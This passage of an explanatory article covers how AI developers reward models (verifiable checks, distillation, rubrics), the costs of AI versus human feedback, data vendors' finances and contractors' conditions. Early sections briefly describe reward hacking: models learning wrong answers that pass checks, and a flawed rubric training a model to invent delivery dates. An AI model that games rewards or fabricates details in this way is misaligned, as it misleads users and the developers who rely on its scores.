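Such errors matter most on difficult problems. Suppose a check passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, 82% of its rewards go to correct answers:

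0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.82

If the model is right only 2% of the time, the share of passing answers that are correct falls to 27%. The check is as accurate as before, but the model now produces so many wrong answers that those passing by mistake outnumber the correct ones. Training can make this worse, because the model learns to produce the kinds of wrong answers that pass.

DeepSeek made verifiable rewards widely known with its R1 model in January 2025. It rewarded the model for correct answers to mathematics problems and for programs that passed their tests, and the model learned to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks partly because of the risk of reward hacking.

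### More than one signal per answer

A pass or fail gives the model one piece of information about an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. By 2026, several developers also used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token that the student writes. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with newer forms of distillation. One common version uses

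signal for a token = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the signal is log 4, or about +1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which APIs rarely provide in full, and usually a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the student. A developer's own models or open-weight ones are therefore better suited as teachers.

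A model can act as its own teacher when it is given hints. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used this method in training its 2026 coding model, Composer 2.5. As Lambert explains in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, a judge checks the model's attempts against a list of bugs and inserts a hint when it finds one. The hint changes the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that follow, and training teaches the model to give those probabilities without the hint. Cursor combines this with other training signals, such as whether the code is correct.

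The judge can still miss a bug or give a bad hint. Cursor's method also works only if the model can use the hint, so it can't teach a skill the model lacks completely.

### Marking against a rubric

Most requests have no reference answer that a program can check a response against. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to such requests. A language model or a paid expert writes a list of criteria for each prompt. A judge then decides which criteria a response meets, and the total becomes the reward.

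Here is an invented rubric for the parcel apology, with two possible answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises for the delay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Contains exactly two sentences | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives a new delivery date | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Thanks the customer for waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blames the courier | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | Maximum 14 | 13 | 8 |

Dividing by the maximum gives rewards of 0.93 and 0.57. The judge has to answer five fairly simple questions instead of deciding how good an apology is. A program could even check the number of sentences.

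This rubric also has a serious fault. The prompt doesn't include a new delivery date, so the model can earn those three points only by making one up. Over thousands of training steps, it would learn to invent dates for every late parcel. If someone noticed the problem, the developer could fix it by rewarding a promise to send the date later.

Lambert's example of a prompt-writing template for science questions calls for 7 to 20 criteria, with negative weights for common mistakes. The template gives the model a reference answer, so the developer needs one for every question. Some developers instead start with a general rubric for a whole subject and adapt it to each prompt.

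Marking answers against a rubric can be expensive. Checking 10 criteria separately for each of four million answers takes 40 million requests. At 830 input tokens per request, these would cost about $83,000 through GPT-4o or $13,000 with the self-run judge from the earlier example. Checking all 10 criteria in one request is much cheaper, but the judge's overall assessment of an answer may then affect the individual marks.

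The wording of the criteria can greatly affect how well a model's scores match human rankings. Yuan and colleagues compared two scoring prompts on the same model before training it on any examples of judging. With one prompt, the model awarded a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and completeness. With the other, it chose one of five descriptions of overall quality. The first prompt's scores agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, and the second's on only 26.6%. The second result may have been below chance because the model gave many answers the same score.

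That experiment tested a general scale and measured agreement. It did not test a separate rubric for each prompt or measure the results of training. Lambert writes that several research groups achieved meaningful improvements in scientific reasoning and factuality with the newer method in 2025.

### Did cost drive the shift?

If cost were the main reason for these methods, the researchers who developed them should have emphasised it. Most gave other reasons.

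| Source | Main reasons for the method |
|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Use AI to help supervise AI; avoid evasive answers; make the rules visible; change the rules without collecting new labels |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect; AI judges make too many errors when answers are similar |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | Human ability and an unchanging reward model limit how far training can go |
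| Lambert and colleagues, 2024 | Improve specific skills where answers are checkable |

Only the RLCD paper bases its argument mainly on the expense of human data. Bai and colleagues say that AI supervision may be more efficient than human feedback. They also hope that fewer people will have to do the unpleasant work of provoking models into writing harmful text, but their experiment relied on tens of thousands of prompts that people had written for that purpose.

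Stated reasons can be incomplete, since researchers are more likely to advertise better results than lower costs. Anthropic's case provides firmer evidence that speed and control were at least as important as the price of a label. The company had already collected human labels for harmlessness, so replacing them in this experiment didn't save the money it had spent on them. But the labellers had rewarded evasive answers. To correct this with human feedback, Anthropic would have had to write new instructions and collect new labels. With AI feedback, it could edit a principle and run the judge again, and it did so when the model's answers became too accusatory.

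For small developers, price mattered more than speed. Lambert puts the cost of AI feedback at less than one cent per prompt, at most a hundredth of his estimate for human data, and says that this opened RLHF experiments to people who previously couldn't afford them. A university group that can't pay for any human labels can't do the project at all without cheap feedback.

Lambert argues, however, that AI feedback became practical only with models as capable as GPT-4, and that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were too unreliable as judges. The Tencent experiment supports his view. GPT-3.5's labels were very cheap, but training on them lowered the model's benchmark scores.

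Other results suggest that the threshold depended on the task. Anthropic's judge worked for harmlessness before GPT-4 came out, and Llama 2 could judge its own answers after being trained on 1,630 examples. Both projects still relied on human data, and neither showed that its judge could handle difficult mathematics. With GPT-4, developers could use one judge for many kinds of request with much less preparation, which probably explains why the practice then spread quickly.

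Cost therefore explains much of the move from human to AI feedback among small developers, but less of it at large laboratories. It is a weak explanation for moving from an API to a self-run judge, because that move became harder to justify on price as APIs got cheaper. The price of labels explains even less of the use of verifiable rewards. These gave Tülu 3 a more reliable signal than its reward model did, but each run took hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours.

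## Why do laboratories still pay people for data?

Laboratories still pay people because AI judges and automatic checks need tasks, criteria and correct answers, and nobody has published these for much professional work. Data vendors' sales have risen steeply even as AI labels have become almost free. But those sales cover every kind of human data, from travel-booking exercises to home videos for training robots. The published figures don't list preference data separately, so it may account for little of the growth.

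### What the vendors earn

Mercor's finances are the best documented. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT.

Contractors received about two thirds of that money, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. That would be about $409 million, leaving Mercor about $205 million for staff, computing and everything else.

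The larger figures in the press are usually run rates, meaning the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced sales of $250 million in the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. That is a run rate of $3 billion, although monthly sales averaged $102 million in the first half of the year.

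| Vendor | Gross revenue | Left after contractors' pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | About $205 million | Financial documents |
| Mercor | $3 billion a year at its latest monthly pace | About $1 billion, if contractors still get two thirds | Chief executive's post |
| Handshake's AI business | About $1 billion a year | About $300 million | Chief executive in a podcast |
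| Micro1 | $500 million a year at its recent pace | $150–200 million | One unnamed source |
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion in 2024 | Not available | Forbes interview with its founder |

Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) describes how Handshake, a job site for American students, began selling training data alongside its older business. The Micro1 figures come from TechCrunch via Inc. Russia. The source for Surge AI is *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄小艺 and 王兆洋, 2026), a Chinese-language investigation of data vendors. *Feeding the machine* (2025) also puts Surge above $1 billion for 2024, ahead of Scale AI's reported $870 million.

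How large a vendor's business looks depends on whether it is measured by gross revenue or by what the vendor keeps after paying contractors. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). That is about seven times its gross run rate, but about 20 times what it would keep.

### What Chinese laboratories spend

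In August 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two data-labelling entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard this figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is therefore a second-hand estimate, and it includes all kinds of data labelling.

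The sales figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of this estimate. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, puts Mercor's Chinese sales at about 2% of its second-quarter revenue. Since Mercor took in $614 million over two quarters, that is at most $12 million for the quarter, or less than $50 million a year. AfterQuery, a smaller American vendor, reportedly gets half of its $100 million a year from China, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*. Together, that is less than $100 million a year. Either Surge AI and Turing, which also appear in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, supply much of the rest, or the estimate is too high.

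Chinese laboratories also buy data within China. Unnamed insiders told 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 that a record of how someone used an app can sell for ¥1,000 to ¥3,000, and a full record of an office task for about ¥10,000. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba reportedly increased their outside purchases in 2026, while Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, buys little.

### From choosing answers to simulating an office

The work has changed over the years. A Mercor vice-president, Chirag Mahapatra, recalled in the same investigation that early workers sorted spam and marked stop signs in photographs for self-driving cars. Later, annotators chose the best of several answers. Mercor then began hiring people with doctorates and mathematics olympiad medals to write solutions and set marking criteria.

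A laboratory's typical order now combines a task, an environment and a way of checking the result. The environment is software in which the model can act. In a simple case, the model enters invoices into an expenses system, and a program compares the amounts and dates with the correct ones.

A harder task might begin with a manager's message: "I want to see someone in Shanghai next week, please arrange it." The model has to search old messages to find out who the manager means, check the calendar and book the trip. The vendor supplies a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that respond to whatever the model does, and resets them after each attempt. Many vendors still deliver only a recording of one correct way to do the task, which is little use if the model tries another. Some vendors buy the emails and work records of bankrupt companies to make the simulated office realistic.

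A program can confirm that an email went out, but it may miss that the model chose the wrong recipient or forgot the attachment. Laboratories therefore pay experts to write rubrics for the parts that are hard to check, sometimes with more than 100 criteria. The experts also write reference answers. *Feeding the machine* calls preferences between two answers a crude signal, because they give less information. If someone prefers one emailed travel plan to another, the preference doesn't show whether the hotel or a missing attachment decided it.

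Building programming environments can require less new work from experts because vendors buy companies' code histories, which contain old bugs and the engineers' repairs. The model receives the code from before a repair, and a test checks whether the model has fixed the bug.

### One rubric, 800 judgements

ChinaTalk gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. A vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires management consultants or designers to write a rubric for a good slide deck.

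Suppose one consultant spends three hours writing a task and its rubric, and a second spends an hour reviewing them. Mercor's experts earn more than $85 an hour on average, according to Sacra's investor profile, *Mercor*. At $85, the four hours cost $340. If contractors receive two thirds of what the buyer pays, the task costs the buyer $510, excluding the PowerPoint copy. The hours, and the numbers of slide decks below, are assumptions.

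The developer adds the task and rubric to its training program. Each time the task comes up, the model makes 16 slide decks and a judge marks each one against the rubric. If the task comes up ten times in a training run, the judge marks 160 decks. The developer then uses the task in four more runs, with newer versions of the model or different settings, which brings the total to 800 decks.

cost per judgement = rubric price / number of answers marked + judge's cost per answer

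At GPT-4o's 2025 price, a judge that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100 costs about half a cent per deck. Including the cost of the rubric, one judgement costs $3.19 if the developer uses the rubric in a single run and 64 cents if the developer uses it in all five. If the developer sent a separate request of the same length for each of 50 criteria, the judge would cost about 24 cents per deck, and one judgement over the five runs would cost about 88 cents.

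If a consultant instead spent five minutes marking each deck, 800 decks would take 67 hours and cost the developer $8,500. The rubric takes as much expert time as marking 48 decks, so it starts to save money the fourth time the task comes up.

A rubric also avoids much of the waiting described earlier, because it can be used on answers from a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas a comparison applies only to two particular answers. A rubric still becomes less useful once the model meets nearly every criterion on every attempt, because the marks no longer separate good decks from better ones. An error in a rubric also does more damage than a careless label, since the judge repeats it in every mark.

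The vendor can sell the same rubric again, often without paying its author again. If it sold the rubric to five buyers at $510 each, it would bring in $2,550 for $340 of expert work, and its gross margin would rise from 33% to 87%. That is within the 80–90% range that Inc. Russia gives for Micro1's reusable data. According to ChinaTalk, American laboratories may pay four or five times the normal price for exclusive use, about what the vendor would earn from four or five customers.

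### Does cheap computation make experts more valuable?

When an AI judge can apply a rubric for half a cent, a consultant who spends an hour writing rubrics affects far more training than one who spends it choosing between answers. This could explain why laboratories spend more on people as computation gets cheaper.

Developers seem to use computation to get more out of expert work. A laboratory that buys 100,000 items may rewrite them into 300,000, according to 黄小艺 and 王兆洋. Huxiu reports that leading teams now use about as much computing power after pretraining as during it, so they can train on each purchased task more times. Foody, whose company sells specialised knowledge, says in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) that demand for it "compounds" as models improve.

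But software also replaces experts. Handshake is developing automatic graders, including one called Gandalf, and Micro1 uses software to describe videos without human help. ChinaTalk expects that a developer who waits long enough could have a model such as GPT-6 Astra make the slides, or even the practice environment.

Mercor's forecasts suggest that experts will receive a smaller share of what laboratories pay. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it predicts 56% by 2030, according to 茄子. If contractors' pay makes up nearly all the direct cost, their share would fall from about 73% in 2025 to 44% in 2030. They could still earn more in total if sales keep growing.

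Rising revenue is weak evidence on its own, partly because vendors are also finding new customers. Mercor more than doubled its customers in a year, to over 100. Checking whether pay for the same expert task rose after AI judges became cheap would be a better test. Still, this explanation fits the change in what vendors sell, since laboratories are buying more of the material they can reuse through computation.

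### Are people still better at some of the work?

Programmers have left an unusually complete record of their work on the internet, including code, questions, solutions and tests. Huxiu contrasts this with petroleum engineering, where engineers decide what to do next by combining well measurements, old files and specialist software, and little of that process is public. A language model can't reliably judge such decisions if it has never seen how people make them. In that case, the laboratory is paying for knowledge the model lacks rather than for a person's preference between two answers.

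ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* partly credits expert datasets for models' progress since laboratories collected most of the web. In a result published by Mercor and summarised by EconoTimes, an open-weight Qwen model was trained on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share it solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 tasks to 131. At the illustrative $510 each, the training tasks would have cost almost $1 million.

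The result shows that the training helped, but not that people had to write the tasks, because there was no comparison with tasks written by a model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* did compare AI guided by humans with AI alone and found that the guidance helped, but it tested only preference data and didn't use the strongest AI judges available.

Copying a stronger model can also be cheaper than hiring experts. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese laboratory could ask Astra or Claude Fable for many good slide decks and train on those, if it ignored the providers' terms. A laboratory with the best model in a field has no stronger one to copy, so it has more reason to pay people, especially where results are hard to check.

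### Do buyers know what the data is worth?

Some of the spending may be wasted. Environments can disappoint buyers as much as the unused comparisons that Lambert describes, because the copied software may have bugs or the rubric may reward the wrong behaviour. ChinaTalk relays reports that Chinese laboratories buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they trust those companies to have found the good ones. This saves testing, but it only works if Anthropic and OpenAI tested the products carefully.

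A developer can measure a dataset's value directly with an ablation, training the model with and without the data and comparing the results. This can cost more than the data. At the rental price assumed earlier, comparing two reinforcement learning runs of the largest Tülu 3 model would cost about $70,000. A small model is much cheaper to test, but its scores vary with the random seed, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison many times to detect a modest improvement.

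Faulty tests can go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI checked 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark may be lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. But private environments get less outside scrutiny than a public benchmark.

Unnamed insiders in 黄小艺 and 王兆洋's investigation say buyers have become stricter. Developers have started to calculate returns and run ablations, and some have blacklisted vendors after finding their data in disarray. The insiders also describe vendors passing off synthetic data as expert work. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that vendors' customers have cut their spending from time to time.

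Evidence also suggests that some laboratories know what they are buying. One researcher described a team that divides its model's abilities into more than 20 basic skills and 80 to 90 fields of use, adds data for the weak ones and checks which improve. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, believes environments from Surge AI played a major part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Mercor's run rate rose from $2 billion in June 2026 to $3 billion that autumn, so any tightening hasn't stopped its growth. Unmeasured purchases probably explain part of the total, but nobody has published enough ablations to say how much.

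### What happens to the workers

Higher spending by laboratories doesn't give contractors steady work. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications specialist it calls Victoria, who worked on a project for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers who took longer lost pay. The workforce also tripled, so tasks disappeared within seconds. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed only three hours in her last two weeks combined.

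She wasn't paid for the time she spent waiting for tasks, so the advertised rate overstated what she earned:

effective hourly pay = hourly rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Someone who works three hours at $85 an hour and waits another ten hours unpaid earns about $20 an hour overall. Short time limits may also harm the data. A worker close to the limit may skip a final check, and any mistake left in a rubric affects every answer the judge marks with it.

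Another interviewee, Deniz, spent two years on a project for the Russian technology company Yandex before he and about 30 colleagues learned by email that it was over. The newer kinds of data may make projects end more often. 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 explain that once a vendor has covered one branch of law, the laboratory wants a different branch in the next batch, which requires different lawyers. Deniz and the earlier interviewee are only two workers, and Bianet notes that others benefit from the flexible hours and high pay.

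Several disputes have reached the courts. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring, workers' employment status and psychological harm from disturbing material. Surge AI faces claims of wage theft. Contractors sued Mercor after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers.

In China, Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert platforms pay teachers, architects and other professionals by the task. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports pay of ¥100 to ¥500 per task for work that can take hours, such as drafting legal advice or assessing a company's profitability. The platforms keep broad rights to reuse the results commercially without paying the professional again.
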